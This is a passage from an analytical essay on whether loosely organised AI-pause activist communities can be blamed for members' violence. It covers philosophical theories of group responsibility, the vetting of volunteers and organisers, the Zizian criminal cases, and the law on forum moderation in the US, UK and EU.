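Lewis denied that anything except an individual can bear moral responsibility, and R. S. Downie argued in 1969 that a moral fault requires a faulty decision, which only an individual can make. List replies that an organisation's acts depend on its members without being their acts, just as a woman's acts depend on her brain but are not her brain's acts. The comparison is imperfect because members, unlike parts of a brain, can object to what their organisation is doing. Any of the three moderators could have called the result absurd and asked for another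 vote.

In a small team, people can quickly reopen a bad decision, so somebody is usually to blame if they don't. In a ferry company with hundreds of staff, each of whom sees only a small part of the work, it is more likely that no individual is to blame. Most campaign groups are small, so Lewis and List would seldom disagree in practice about whether somebody had failed, but they would disagree about whether the group was also to blame.

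### Five communities

| Community | Who can decide for it | Can it be blamed? |
|---|---|---|
| A charity with a board | The board | Yes |
| The charity's chat server | The charity, and moderators within limits | The charity can, but the users as a body cannot |
| A forum run by a small team | The team | The team can, but the users as a body cannot |
| A hashtag | Nobody | No |
| A whole movement | Nobody | No, though some groups in it can |

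The board of the Dutch foundation behind PauseAI's server can ask whether it is right to admit strangers without checks, find out how other groups handle this, and change the rules or close the server. The foundation therefore meets all three conditions and *can* be blamed, but a critic would still have to show that it made a bad decision or neglected something it should have dealt with.

The server's users are in a different position from the board, although many of them want the same things. They could hold a poll, but nobody has agreed to follow the result and the foundation could ignore it. They have no say over who joins. Each has read a different fraction of the messages, so the users as a body don't know what is going on. "The server let this happen" can only mean that the foundation or its moderators did. The moderators may be a small group agent of their own if they discuss and decide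 things together, but they are responsible only for what the foundation has left to them. If one person owns and runs a server alone, there is no group to blame.

Users can still act together. A few hundred of them might agree to flood an executive's inbox with abuse at noon. *The collective fallacy* (2013) argues that a group's ability to act together does not show that the group is itself a moral agent. The people who sent the abuse are each to blame for taking part in it.

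Forums such as LessWrong complicate this picture because readers vote on posts, and the votes affect how prominently the site displays them. The resulting ranking looks a little like a decision. List says that even a thermostat counts as a very simple agent, since it registers the temperature, has a target and acts to reach it. But a thermostat can't evaluate whether its target is a good one, and neither can a voting system. The system could put a post defending sabotage at the top of the page, just above one condemning it. The team that runs the forum can consider whether that is acceptable and change how the votes work.

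A hashtag has no owner who could stop anyone from using it, and some of its users are mocking it. Supporters of a movement share aims and often know one another, but the movement can't meet, vote or expel members. PauseAI, for example, has no vote on the illegal blockades that Stop AI plans. If List and Pettit are right, Krishnan's complaint about "the doomers" has to be about particular speakers and organisations, and he would need to say which.

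### Strangers who should have organised

Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be to blame. She imagined seven strangers in a subway car. One attacks another while the remaining five sit and watch. None of the five could safely restrain him alone, but together they could do it easily. Held thought we may blame the five as a collection, because any reasonable person could see what they needed to do.

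In another of Held's cases, strangers find a man trapped in a collapsed building. They could free him together, but they disagree about how and so do nothing. Although the right method isn't obvious, they clearly need to choose one. Held thought they might be to blame for failing to organize themselves into a group that could decide.

On a chat server, one person can usually report a threat alone, so Held's argument adds nothing to ordinary blame for keeping quiet. It matters only when people have to act together. Suppose a user writes that an executive "won't wake up tomorrow". One reader knows his real name, another knows which city he lives in, and a third saw him ask where to buy fuel. The police could do little with any one of these facts, but they could find him with all three.

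If the three readers are in the same conversation and can see that each knows something, they ought to pool what they know, and Held would blame them if they don't. If each is reading alone, they don't know there is anything to pool. Schmid explains this difference in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* by arguing that strangers are a suitable target for blame if they have the right practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. He thinks this knowledge matters more to acting together than organisation does.

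Stephanie Collins described such cases without blaming a collection. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), she argued that when a task needs an organised group and none exists, individuals have a duty to take steps towards forming one. In the example, each reader would have a duty to write something like "I know where he lives, who knows his name?" Collins's disagreement with Held makes little practical difference here, because Held also thought that blaming a random collection means blaming each person in it.

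### Mobs, firms and a Sunday club

David Miller, a British political theorist, proposed two ways a loosely connected group can share responsibility. The first concerns like-minded groups. In his example, a mob rampages through a neighbourhood. Some people smash windows, some shout threats, and others run alongside and urge them on. He held that all of them are responsible for the damage and, other things being equal, should share the cost equally, because each contributed to something that was certain to hurt people.

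Miller's second model concerns cooperative practices. In his example, employees who control their firm vote to keep dumping chemicals in a river because a cleaner method would cost more. Miller thought that the employees who voted against this should also help pay for the clean-up, since they draw an income from the firm and had a fair chance to persuade the others. He did not claim that these dissenters deserve blame or punishment.

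Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, rejects both models. Miller said that the members of the mob should pay equal shares, partly because nobody can work out how much each person did. Steinhoff replies that if one of two identical twins committed a murder and nobody can tell which, it doesn't follow that both are responsible. He also argues that the mob contains several smaller groups, such as the people who broke things and the people who only shouted, and that Miller gives no good reason to treat them as one.

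Steinhoff's counterexample to the second model fits open communities well. Wong belongs to the Sunday Afternoon Club, whose members vote each week on what to do and usually finish in a bar. Another member, Lee, starts a fight every third night or so. Wong votes to exclude Lee, but the majority always outvotes him. Wong enjoys the club and has a fair say in it, so on Miller's model he seems to owe compensation to the people Lee hits. Steinhoff thinks it obvious that Lee alone should pay.

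He is surely right that Wong should not be held responsible. A firm that dumps chemicals does so to make its product, but Lee's fights don't serve the club's purpose. It is less obvious that only Lee is at fault. The majority knows what Lee does in bars and keeps taking him to them. The club also has a procedure for excluding people and has repeatedly used it to keep him. If List and Pettit are right that groups can be blamed, this club is a good candidate, even though Wong is blameless.

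Miller's models apply to few people on a campaign server. Users who cheer on an attacker while he broadcasts from outside a house resemble the people running alongside the mob, but people who posted in the same server last month do not. Ordinary users get benefits such as news and company from a server, but they usually have no vote on how it works, so they lack the fair chance to influence it that Miller requires. His first model also gets weaker as the group grows. Ulaş (2011), in *Miller's models and their applicability to nations*, argues that in a very large group the shared outlook becomes too vague to have caused anything. That paper is about nations, but the same is true of everybody who worries about AI.

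### Duties without a decision procedure

A group that can't be blamed for the past might still have duties for the future. In *Group Duties* (2019), Collins divides groups into three kinds:

- A *collective* has a way of making decisions as a group, which its members are at least tacitly committed to following and which can take moral considerations into account.
- A *coalition* consists of people who openly share a goal and are disposed to work with one another towards it, but who have no such procedure. Environmentalists are an example.
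- A *combination* is any other set of people.

Collins argues that only collectives can have duties of their own. When people say that a coalition or combination must do something, they can sensibly mean only that each person in it has a duty to act in response to the others. Each member of a coalition should work out what pattern of actions would achieve the shared goal and do her part, assuming the others will do theirs. A member of a combination can't assume that, so she has to decide what to do given what the others are likely to do.

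A group needs very little to be a collective. Collins thinks that three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on where to have lunch probably qualify. A dozen protesters who make decisions in a shared chat would also qualify, whether or not a court would let anyone sue them as a group. The users of a large campaign server are probably a combination, since they include journalists, opponents and people who joined by accident. Many of them also belong to a wider coalition of people who want to slow down AI. Collins notes that protest movements often begin as combinations, become coalitions and then collectives, and may later revert.

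Writers on social movements have recently challenged her view. Bill Wringe had already argued that a group without a decision procedure can have a duty if its members share the sense that "we" have it. *How Social Movements Bear Collective Duties* agrees that no procedure is needed, but bases the duties on the members' shared moral certainties. *From the Collective Obligations of Social Movements to the Individual Obligations of Their Members* divides movements into campaigns, struggles and agitations, and argues that all three can have obligations because of what they are able to do. One result, which it calls surprising, is that belonging to a movement can oblige members of an oppressed group to resist their own oppression.

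These theories explain why a civil rights campaigner might say "we must keep this peaceful" and mean more than "I must". They work less well as a basis for blame. If the duty to keep a movement peaceful belongs to the movement itself and someone breaches that duty, no one can answer for the movement, explain what went wrong or promise to do better. Collins's account at least identifies people who can. An organiser who hears a new volunteer admire the April attack should challenge him, and should expect organisers elsewhere in the movement to do the same.

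### Can a group escape blame by staying disorganised?

If blame requires a decision procedure, campaigners seem to have a reason not to have one:

1. Only a group that can make decisions as a group can be blamed.
2. People can avoid giving their group any way of making decisions.
3. So people can put their group beyond blame by leaving it disorganised.

Exempting disorganised groups from blame would reward those that take the least care. One objection is that keeping a group disorganised on purpose is itself a decision. If five founders agree that their server will have no rules so that nobody can hold them responsible, they have decided something together, and on Collins's undemanding definition they are a collective. They are much like a man who gets drunk knowing that he will drive home. *Group Responsibility and Historicism* notes that philosophers disagree about how far an agent's history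 matters to responsibility, but agree that an agent can be indirectly responsible through such earlier choices.

Most loose groups are loose because nobody organised them, and in such a case there may be no group to blame. Strangers who have drifted into a chat channel have done nothing wrong by not organising. But if Held is right, blame for a random collection of people falls on each of them, whereas blame for an organised group does not automatically fall on its members. So when a serious threat appears in the channel, the people who can see it can't excuse themselves by saying that a committee should have responded.

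List suggests that powerful organisations in high-stakes settings should have to show that they have proper procedures before receiving a licence or a corporate charter. Under that rule, a company as badly run as the ferry operator could never have carried passengers. Extending the rule to campaign groups would be absurd, because a chat server is far less dangerous than a ferry and governments would be tempted to refuse licences to their critics.

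### Do rules and moderators make a group easier to blame?

A foundation whose moderators read messages has more information and control than one that doesn't moderate its server, and it may be to blame for ignoring something the other foundation would never have seen. A cautious founder might conclude that not moderating is safer.

Being open to blame is not a harm in itself. Children become easier to blame as they grow up, but that is no reason for them to avoid learning right from wrong. Suppose ten serious threats appear on a server over several years. If the server has no moderators, nobody responds to any of them. If it has moderators, they notice eight, handle seven well and carelessly ignore one. The moderated server is plainly better, even though it can be blamed for the threat its moderators ignored. A founder who chose to have no moderators is also open to blame if he knew that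 threats were likely. Justice Blackmun would not let the engineers' society protect itself by staying ignorant in this way.

The cautious founder can answer that the public does not reason like this, because people blame what they can see, and moderation leaves records. Because a PauseAI moderator had warned Daniel Moreno-Gama about one of his messages, critics could say that the group had noticed him. Without moderators, there would have been no warning to point to. This is a real incentive not to moderate, but it comes from a fault in how people assign blame. Critics can correct that fault by asking what the message contained and what a sensible moderator would have done about it. They would learn almost nothing from a warning for rudeness and a good deal more from one for praising arson, though the second would also show that somebody had objected.

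### What it costs members who did nothing

Blaming an organisation does not mean blaming everyone in it. List would look for people who knowingly and voluntarily designed the organisation, authorised its decisions or carried them out. In a campaign group, these might be the founders who wrote the joining rules, board members and moderators. People who only have an account have done none of these things.

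Collins and de Haan argue in *Interconnected Blameworthiness* that each person is to blame for more of what the others did when they had shared intentions, influenced one another and had common knowledge of what was going on. On this view, five moderators who discussed a user every week would each be to blame for more of what the others did than five users who never spoke to one another. How much each person is to blame is a separate question, and depends mostly on what she herself controlled.

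Penalising a group can also harm people who are not to blame. List mentions fines and restrictions on what an organisation may do. If a court fined PauseAI's foundation, the money would come from what donors had given to its campaign, and closing the server would punish every user. A fine can still be fair if it compensates somebody who was hurt, because otherwise the victim bears the whole loss. Wong might reasonably accept higher fees if the club had to pay for a barman's broken jaw. A penalty is much harder to justify if all anyone gets from it is the satisfaction of seeing the group suffer.

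People can also ask a group to put something right without blaming it. According to the Carnegie Council's review of Miller's book, he holds that a duty to help can rest on having caused the harm, having benefited, being able to help or belonging to the same community. For example, an organiser can raise money for a guard injured near her protest without admitting that the protest was wrong.

Damage to reputation spreads further than any other harm, and no court decides who should bear it. An employer who reads that "PauseAI" was behind a firebombing is unlikely to find out which of the organisations with that name ran the server. A volunteer who had only handed out leaflets for the American group could lose her job over a chat room she had never visited.

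## Vetting of members and volunteers

A group that is not to blame for one attack may still have a duty to make another less likely. The most obvious precaution is vetting, or checking people before they may join or hold a role. PauseAI, for example, could start requiring a name, two references and an interview before letting strangers into its Discord server. Checking everyone this way would do very little good, but checking the few people who hold power in a group takes little effort and is often worthwhile. The difference is largely due to the number of people involved.

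### Two people in twenty thousand

Suppose a server has 20,000 members, two of whom will attempt violence. Its administrators have a remarkably good screen, which flags 90% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

- *Dangerous people flagged:* 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average.
- *Harmless people flagged:* 0.01 × 19,998, or about 200.
- *Chance that a flagged person is dangerous:* 1.8 ÷ 201.8, or about 0.9%.

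The screen flags about 202 people, of whom about two are dangerous. It classifies 99% of members correctly, but about 99% of the people it flags are harmless, because harmless members outnumber dangerous ones by ten thousand to one. For half the flags to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag only one harmless member in 11,000.

A flag raises the chance that someone is dangerous from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112, which may be reason enough to read that person's recent posts. It is far too weak to justify banning 200 harmless people or giving their names to the police. A second screen of the flagged members, equally accurate and completely independent, would leave three or four people, nearly half of them dangerous. But real checks are seldom independent, since a dark sense of humour that alarms one moderator will probably alarm the next.

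Probably no campaign group has a screen nearly this good, because so few members have ever attacked anyone that there is little to learn from. Vetting also assesses people only when they join. Daniel Moreno-Gama was about 18 when he joined PauseAI's server, and according to his lawyer he first saw a psychiatrist almost two years later. An interviewer would probably have seen only a teenager worried about AI when he joined.

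### Thirty organisers

The table shows the results if the group applies the same screen only to its thirty organisers, who can spend its money, look up supporters' addresses or change the passwords.

| Whom the group screens, and for what | People who fit | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 members, for violence | 2 | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
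| 30 organisers, for violence | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.9% |
| 30 organisers, for serious abuse of the role | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 76% |

If organisers are no more violent than anyone else, a flag for violence is just as unreliable as before. But screening only the thirty organisers will usually flag no one, so the group no longer has 200 innocent people to deal with. The group can also replace the questionnaire with something better, a long conversation with each applicant and calls to people who have worked with them. At three hours per person, this would take 90 hours for thirty organisers. For the whole server it would take 60,000 hours, or about a year's full-time work for thirty people.

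The bigger change is in what the group screens for. An organiser can embezzle donations, leak home addresses, bully newcomers or send a threat from the official account, all much more common than attempted murder. The last row assumes that one organiser in thirty would do something like this. That figure is invented, but at any similar rate, most flags would be correct.

### What groups ask for

PauseAI deliberately accepts strangers. Its *Values* lists "Anyone can contribute" as a principle and explains that volunteers help the group get things done without much funding. Its *Code of Conduct*, which covers all its events and online spaces, forbids threats, harassment and sharing people's private information. Protesters also accept the eight commitments in its *Protesters Code of Conduct*, including nonviolence in word and deed, obeying the law and reporting threatening behaviour.

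PauseAI asks more of people who take on work. It tells people who want to join its software team to make sure they have signed the volunteer agreement. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2026), volunteers who can see personal data must also sign a strict confidentiality agreement. Its *Safeguarding Protocol* mentions background checks only for people who work with minors, and leaves the details to local requirements.

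PauseAI US is stricter. After the scare over Stop AI's co-founder in November 2025, it said that its volunteers must sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and follow the law (PauseAI US, 2025). It inspects the signs people bring to its protests and rejects some, such as those showing blood, and it assigns a volunteer to make sure that nobody obstructs the pavement. It also fills local leadership posts by application, and in 2025 it was looking for people who knew about AI governance and could spare five to ten hours a week.

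Stop AI describes itself in its published proposal as a "non-violent civil resistance organization". A newcomer who reads this learns what the group stands for but has not promised anything.

Older movements also use written agreements. Greenpeace's *Volunteer Agreement Form* requires people to read and accept its guidelines before joining any volunteer group. The *Volunteer Agreement & other Policies* of Animal Rebellion, a British animal rights movement, sets out what people must accept before they act on its behalf. At Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement known for blocking roads, anyone who can see personal data has to sign an agreement, including people who only keep a list of who is coming to an action, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *The XRUK Volunteer Agreement*. Group administrators can look up which version each person signed.

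Martin Luther King's Birmingham campaign demanded much more of its volunteers. They signed a pledge of ten commitments, one of which was to refrain from violence of "fist, tongue, or heart". They gave up any weapons they were carrying and practised not hitting back in confrontations staged by trainers. King wrote that some volunteers did not pass, and that the campaign gave them errands, typing or telephone calls instead. He was vetting people for one dangerous job, marching towards hostile police, and those who failed could still belong to the movement. The training also let organisers see how people behaved under pressure, which they could not have learned from a signature.

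A signed pledge is nearly useless for screening out violent people, because someone planning a murder will sign it anyway. It does give a nervous volunteer a rule to point to when a friend suggests something stupid, and organisers who remove someone for breaking that rule won't have to argue about whether it existed. It may also help in court, as the NAACP's policy against threats did in the Mississippi boycott case.

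### How Stop AI began

A pledge does exclude people who admit that they intend to break it. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who founded Stop AI in 2024, had both been involved in PauseAI. In February 2024 PauseAI US worked with Kirchner, then organising under the name "No AGI", on a lawful protest outside OpenAI. According to PauseAI US, its leaders would not let the two men take illegal action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors, so the two started their own group. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out."

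PauseAI got what it wanted, since it could truthfully say that the blockades that followed were not its own. The benefit to everyone else was less clear, because the blockades went ahead anyway and the new group brought together people who agreed that breaking the law was justified, without the colleagues who had disagreed. According to Stop AI, Kirchner later renounced nonviolence. On these facts, PauseAI seems to have moved a danger to another group instead of removing it.

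That conclusion assumes that Kirchner would have stayed peaceful in PauseAI, which nobody can know. He was already organising protests under his own banner before the split. PauseAI excluded the two men because they wanted to trespass, and there is no public sign that either was threatening anyone at the time. Kirchner's fellow members of Stop AI would not tolerate violence, and some of them refused him money and told the police that they were worried. If PauseAI had kept the two men by agreeing to the blockades, it would have exposed its other volunteers to the legal risks that Stop AI now faces.

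PauseAI might instead have refused the action but let the people stay. Someone who is barred from chaining doors in a group's name can still come to its social evenings, where somebody will tell him that he is wrong. This works only if he accepts the refusal, and Kirchner and Reichstadter apparently wanted to act more than to argue.

Stop AI later faced a similar choice on a much smaller scale. In a post on X that Goldman quotes, the group wrote that Moreno-Gama had introduced himself on its forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Somebody answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting. The answer was correct and kept talk of violence off the forum, but if the charges against him are true, it did not change his mind. A moderator might have learned something by also asking why he wanted to know, though Moreno-Gama might equally have left without replying.

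Excluding someone protects the group and its remaining members. Whether it protects anyone else depends on where that person goes and whom they meet there.

### The Zizians

The Zizians face the most serious allegations against people from a community concerned with AI. VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026) describes them as a small, loosely connected offshoot of the rationalist movement in the San Francisco Bay Area, whose beliefs reportedly centre on veganism and preventing harm from AI. Rationalists are the people around LessWrong and a few organisations in Berkeley. The group is named after Ziz LaSota, whom the authorities describe as its leader.

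LaSota and several companions had taken part in rationalist events. In November 2019, sheriff's deputies arrested four of them in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, after masked protesters blocked the way at a retreat centre where the Center for Applied Rationality was holding a reunion. The center was a Berkeley nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. One of the four was Alexander Leatham. For Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025), reporters read nearly 1,000 pages of court documents and found five years of delays and disrupted hearings in her cases.

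By the end of the reunion, if not before, the organisers knew that these four were hostile and willing to frighten people, which was ample reason to bar them from every workshop and party. But the organisers could bar them only from their own events, and by 2022 several of the group were living some 20 miles away in Vallejo, on land owned by a landlord, Curtis Lind.

Police or reporters have since linked six deaths to the group, including those of two of its own members. Fortune (2026) and WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* describe the events and the defendants. The middle column of this table contains only accusations.

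| What happened | Whom prosecutors accuse | Last reported state of the case |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, California: Lind shot Emma Borhanian dead during an attack on him | Suri Dao and Leatham, of trying to murder Lind and of murdering Borhanian | Several postponements; Dao's lawyer says his client is not guilty |
| 31 December 2022, Pennsylvania: somebody shot Richard and Rita Zajko at home | Their daughter Michelle Zajko, of murder and conspiracy | Charged in June 2026; she had already denied killing them |
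| January 2025, California: somebody killed Lind | Maximilian Snyder, of murder | Awaiting trial |
| January 2025, Vermont: border agent David Maland and another member of the group died in a shootout | Teresa Youngblut, of murdering Maland | No trial date by June 2026 |

Lind fired the shot that killed Borhanian, but according to Courthouse News, prosecutors charged Dao and Leatham with her murder, arguing that they were responsible for her death. Lind was due to testify against them when he died. In the Vermont case, the Department of Justice has given notice that it will seek the death penalty.

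Pennsylvania prosecutor Tanner Rouse said there was no "smoking gun" against Zajko, only many pieces of evidence collected over years. He believes she did not act alone and may not have fired the shots. In a 20-page memo from jail, Zajko denied that she and her associates were violent and blamed rivals in a Bay Area philosophical movement, who she said wanted to discredit her (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

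None of the charges reported against LaSota is for a killing. She, Zajko and a third defendant face gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland, where LaSota also faces a federal charge of being an armed fugitive. In March 2026 the federal judge ordered an evaluation of her fitness to stand trial, according to The Banner. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that by 12 November she was due to represent herself.

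The people killed were a landlord, a retired-age couple, a border agent and two of the group's own members, none of them an AI developer. Screening for people who wanted to attack AI companies would therefore have been the wrong test. Ozy Brennan, a writer who belongs to the rationalist community, argued in a 2025 essay for the magazine *Asterisk* that the community's most harmful groups were inward-looking and had cut themselves off from outside friends and ordinary work. If that is right, an interview on joining could not have detected the danger, because it grew out of how a few people lived together after they had met. Organisers who had watched for newcomers drifting into such a household might have had a better chance of detecting it, though they could not have made anyone leave.

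### The costs of checking everyone

To vet 20,000 people, a group must first find out who they are. Many people have good reasons to join under a nickname, including employees of AI companies who are worried about their employer's work. European data protection law, which binds PauseAI's Dutch foundation, also restricts what an organisation may record about someone's health or political opinions. A file on 202 suspects, nearly all of them innocent, would be dangerous to hold, since some of them could lose their jobs if it leaked.

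The harmless people a screen flags will tend to be awkward, blunt, mentally ill or writing in a second language. PauseAI's safeguarding protocol treats distress and sudden changes in behaviour as reasons to help someone. If the same signs could get people thrown out, members would learn to hide them, and organisers would lose the best warning they are likely to get.

Activists also worry about infiltration. Strict vetting may not stop a professional infiltrator, who arrives with a prepared story. Mark Kennedy, a British police officer, spent seven years among environmental activists as "Mark Stone". He was generous with his money and his van, and his friends found him out only in 2010. He would have passed almost any interview. Interviews might also exclude genuine applicants, such as an anxious student with a patchy history. Groups that keep hunting for spies also tend to turn on their own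 members, and the suspicion can do more damage than a spy would.

The most serious drawback of vetting is that people a group turns away lose any restraint its company gave them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, said in the same article that ignoring people's concerns about AI can breed resentment and, at the margins, more extreme behaviour. Neither offers a measurement of this effect, and some people surely become more extreme in a group. But vetting that turned away 200 harmless people to catch two dangerous ones would need to do a great deal of good to outweigh the chance that one of the 200 ended up in worse company.

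### Scrutiny in proportion to power

A better rule is to check people in proportion to what a role would let them do to others.

- *Reading and posting.* No check, only rules that everybody can see.
- *Attending a protest.* A promise to stay peaceful, and a steward who knows what to do if somebody breaks it.
- *Working in a team.* A conversation with someone who already belongs to it, and a signed agreement.
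- *Handling money, addresses or passwords, or speaking for the group.* References, a trial period and a second person who can see what the first is doing.
- *Working with children.* Whatever formal background check the law provides.

PauseAI and Extinction Rebellion UK already do some of this. The rule takes little effort and is fair, because someone who asks for power over other people can reasonably expect questions that would be intrusive if he only wanted to read the news channel. The group is also more responsible for an organiser who misuses a list of home addresses it gave him than for a stranger who uses a petrol bomb he got elsewhere.

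Vetting should depend on what a person is able to do in the group, whatever their title. In small groups, people often acquire power by accident. For example, someone who fixes the website one weekend may still have the password three years later, although nobody decided to trust them with it. Reviewing who has access to what twice a year would probably uncover more risk than any questionnaire.

The rule would not have stopped Moreno-Gama, who had no role in either group, and neither would any affordable vetting. To prevent an attack by an occasional poster, an organiser has to rely on what people notice after the poster has joined.

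### A founder who turns

Founders are the hardest case for the rule, because they hold the most power and nobody vetted them. Suppose Erik starts a campaign group, runs it well for three years and then becomes convinced that peaceful protest has failed. He owns the chat server and has the bank login and the addresses of 3,000 supporters. Had he been vetted when he started, he would have passed every check on the list.

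The useful precautions with Erik limit what he can do alone. The bank can require two people to approve each payment. The group can store its list of addresses where nobody can copy all of it unnoticed. On Discord, one account owns each server and the other administrators cannot remove it, so the owner should be an account that the organisation controls, with a password that Erik cannot change alone. A written rule should also let the others suspend any officer without that officer's consent. They need to adopt it while they still trust him, since he is unlikely to agree to it afterwards.

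Such controls sometimes work. According to Stop AI, another member was able to refuse Kirchner when he demanded the group's funds.

People also need a way to report concerns about leaders. PauseAI's safeguarding protocol says that complaints about senior leaders should go to an external adviser or a board member, and it requires that this route always exist. But the published version still lists that person's name as "to be confirmed", so a volunteer who was afraid of a senior leader would not know whom to contact. PauseAI could fix this quickly by naming someone.

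Even with these limits, Erik would keep his friends' phone numbers and his reputation, and he could start another group the next day. People who have worked with him for years are the most likely to notice the change in him, but they will want to believe he is only tired. It would help if they had agreed beforehand, with Erik present, which remarks from any of them would prompt a call to someone outside the group.

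## Moderation of open forums

Anyone could join PauseAI's Discord server or Stop AI's forum, so any influence the two groups had over Daniel Moreno-Gama came from what their moderators did after he joined. According to PauseAI, none of the 34 messages he posted on its server in two years explicitly called for violence, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and warned him about it. He stopped posting on Stop AI's forum after he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned and somebody said yes.

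Stop AI's answer ended the conversation, whereas the warning kept him in a community that disapproved of violence. Duffy reports that he was still posting on PauseAI's server in the weeks before the attack.

*Sam Altman’s Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, reports that the show's staff had also noticed him and contacted him several months before the attack. He posted on Discord as "Butlerian Jihadist" and mentioned "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" to the show's producer, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with killing an insurance executive in 2024. Gadget Review's *Altman Attack Suspect Allegedly Talked About “Luigi’ing” Tech CEOs Online* reports that he said this was what he had asked Stop AI about, and that he played it down in an interview in January.

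That article isn't wholly reliable. It calls Stop AI's server his "staging ground", although the group says he left after one question, and it dates the question to December, whereas Duffy dates it to 2026. But if the article is right about the explanation, a journalist got a far more alarming answer than either group's moderators heard, apparently by asking him what he meant.

### What a moderator could have known

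On 3 December 2025 he wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," according to Goldman. PauseAI exists to persuade people to act, so a moderator who read the message then might have expected a link to a petition to follow, although anyone reading it now will think of the fire at Altman's gate. His username would have looked like a science fiction joke. PauseAI has not said which message led to the warning.

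Hindsight greatly distorts such judgements. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. Of those who knew only what the city had known beforehand, 24% said yes, compared with 57% of those who also knew that a flood had followed.

The moderators also had a lot to read, since the server averages about a hundred messages a day, or roughly 70,000 over the two years. One ambiguous message would have been weak evidence that a member was dangerous. If one member in 10,000 is dangerous, and a dangerous member is 20 times as likely as a harmless one to show each sign in the table, then a member who shows one sign has about a 1 in 500 chance of being dangerous.

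| What somebody knows about the member | Chance that he is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Only that he joined | 1 in 10,000 |
| He posted an ambiguous message | About 1 in 500 |
| He also asked another group whether speaking about violence would get him banned | About 1 in 26 |
| He also told a journalist that he meant killing executives | About 44% |

These figures are invented, and the last is probably too high, because someone who likes dark jokes might do all three things. But PauseAI's moderators apparently knew only about the first sign, and Stop AI's only about the second. The podcast's producer knew about the third and perhaps the second.

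On that evidence, a warning was a reasonable response to one ambiguous message. Whoever answered the question on Stop AI's forum is also hard to blame, since the answer was true and the man had broken no rule. The fairest criticism is that neither group reports taking a minute to ask him what he meant.

### Section 230

American law does not punish a host for missing such signs. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a defamatory message on one of its boards, partly because it moderated them. Prodigy would have been safer if it had removed nothing. Congress responded in 1996 with a law known as Section 230, which has two main parts:

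- No "provider or user" of an online service counts as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else supplied.
- No provider or user is liable for removing, in good faith, material that they consider violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable.

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act covers users as well as providers, so it protects a volunteer who runs a Discord server, as well as Discord itself, from liability for what others post. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a host keeps this protection even after somebody complains about a post. An injured person could therefore rarely win damages from a moderator who ignored a report of a threatening message, though the moderator may be morally to blame.

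The protection does not cover a host's own words, federal crimes, or unlawful material that the host helped to create. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied the last exception to a flat-sharing website that made users answer discriminatory questions. A campaign server that merely contained an executive's home address would probably be protected, but it might not be if its organisers had posted a form asking members to submit such addresses.

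Victims of mass shootings have tried to get round Section 230 by suing over how platforms choose what to show people. After a gunman killed nine people at a black church in Charleston in 2015, the daughter of one victim argued in a lawsuit that Facebook's recommendations had radicalised him. The Fourth Circuit rejected her claim in February 2025 because it considered arranging other people's posts to be part of publishing them.

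In July 2025 a New York appeals court reached a similar result, by three votes to two, in a case over the murder of ten black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. Discord, where the gunman had kept a diary on a private server, was one of the defendants. The majority thought that Section 230 protected the companies if the recommended posts were other people's speech, and that the First Amendment protected them if the recommendations were the companies' own. The dissenters thought the claim was about a dangerous product that its makers had designed to be addictive.

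Other judges have been less generous to platforms. In 2024 the Third Circuit let a mother sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died copying a video of people choking themselves, because the court considered the app's recommendations to be TikTok's own speech. This reasoning hardly affects most Discord channels, which show messages in order. It might matter more to LessWrong or the EA Forum, which rank posts partly by readers' votes, although a ranking that is the same for everyone is very different from a feed personalized for one child.

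Members of both parties in Congress regularly introduce bills to repeal or narrow Section 230. If one passed, a small group could still defend itself by arguing that it had not known of a particular danger or had not owed the victim a duty. But it might first have to pay lawyers for years, as DeRay Mckesson's case illustrates, whereas Section 230 now usually ends such claims early.

### Small forums in Britain and the European Union

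European law is stricter. Britain's *Online Safety Act* (2023) applies to services on which users can see one another's posts, including very small ones and foreign ones with a significant number of British users. Since March 2025 their providers have had to assess in writing how likely users are to encounter illegal material, such as threats to kill or content that encourages terrorism. Providers must also remove such material swiftly once they know about it, and give users an easy way to report it and to complain about moderation decisions.

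Ofcom, the regulator, expects much less of a small, low-risk forum than of Facebook. But it can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In December 2024 the volunteer who ran LFGSS, a London cycling forum, announced that it would close because the legal risk was too much for one person. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its requests for information.

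Under the Act, the provider of a service is whoever controls who can use it. The teams behind LessWrong and the EA Forum control who can use their sites, so they are almost certainly providers if enough British people use them. A Discord server is harder to classify because its owner decides who may enter it, but Discord decides who may use the platform at all. The more natural reading is that the service is Discord as a whole, so the duties fall on the company, though the wording leaves some room for argument.

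The European Union's *Digital Services Act*, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers companies and organisations that store what users post. They are not liable for illegal posts they don't know about, but they lose that protection if they learn of one and do not act quickly. Governments may not require them to monitor everything. Even the smallest must publish their moderation rules, provide a way to report illegal content and explain to users why they removed a post. If they suspect a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety, they must promptly inform the authorities.

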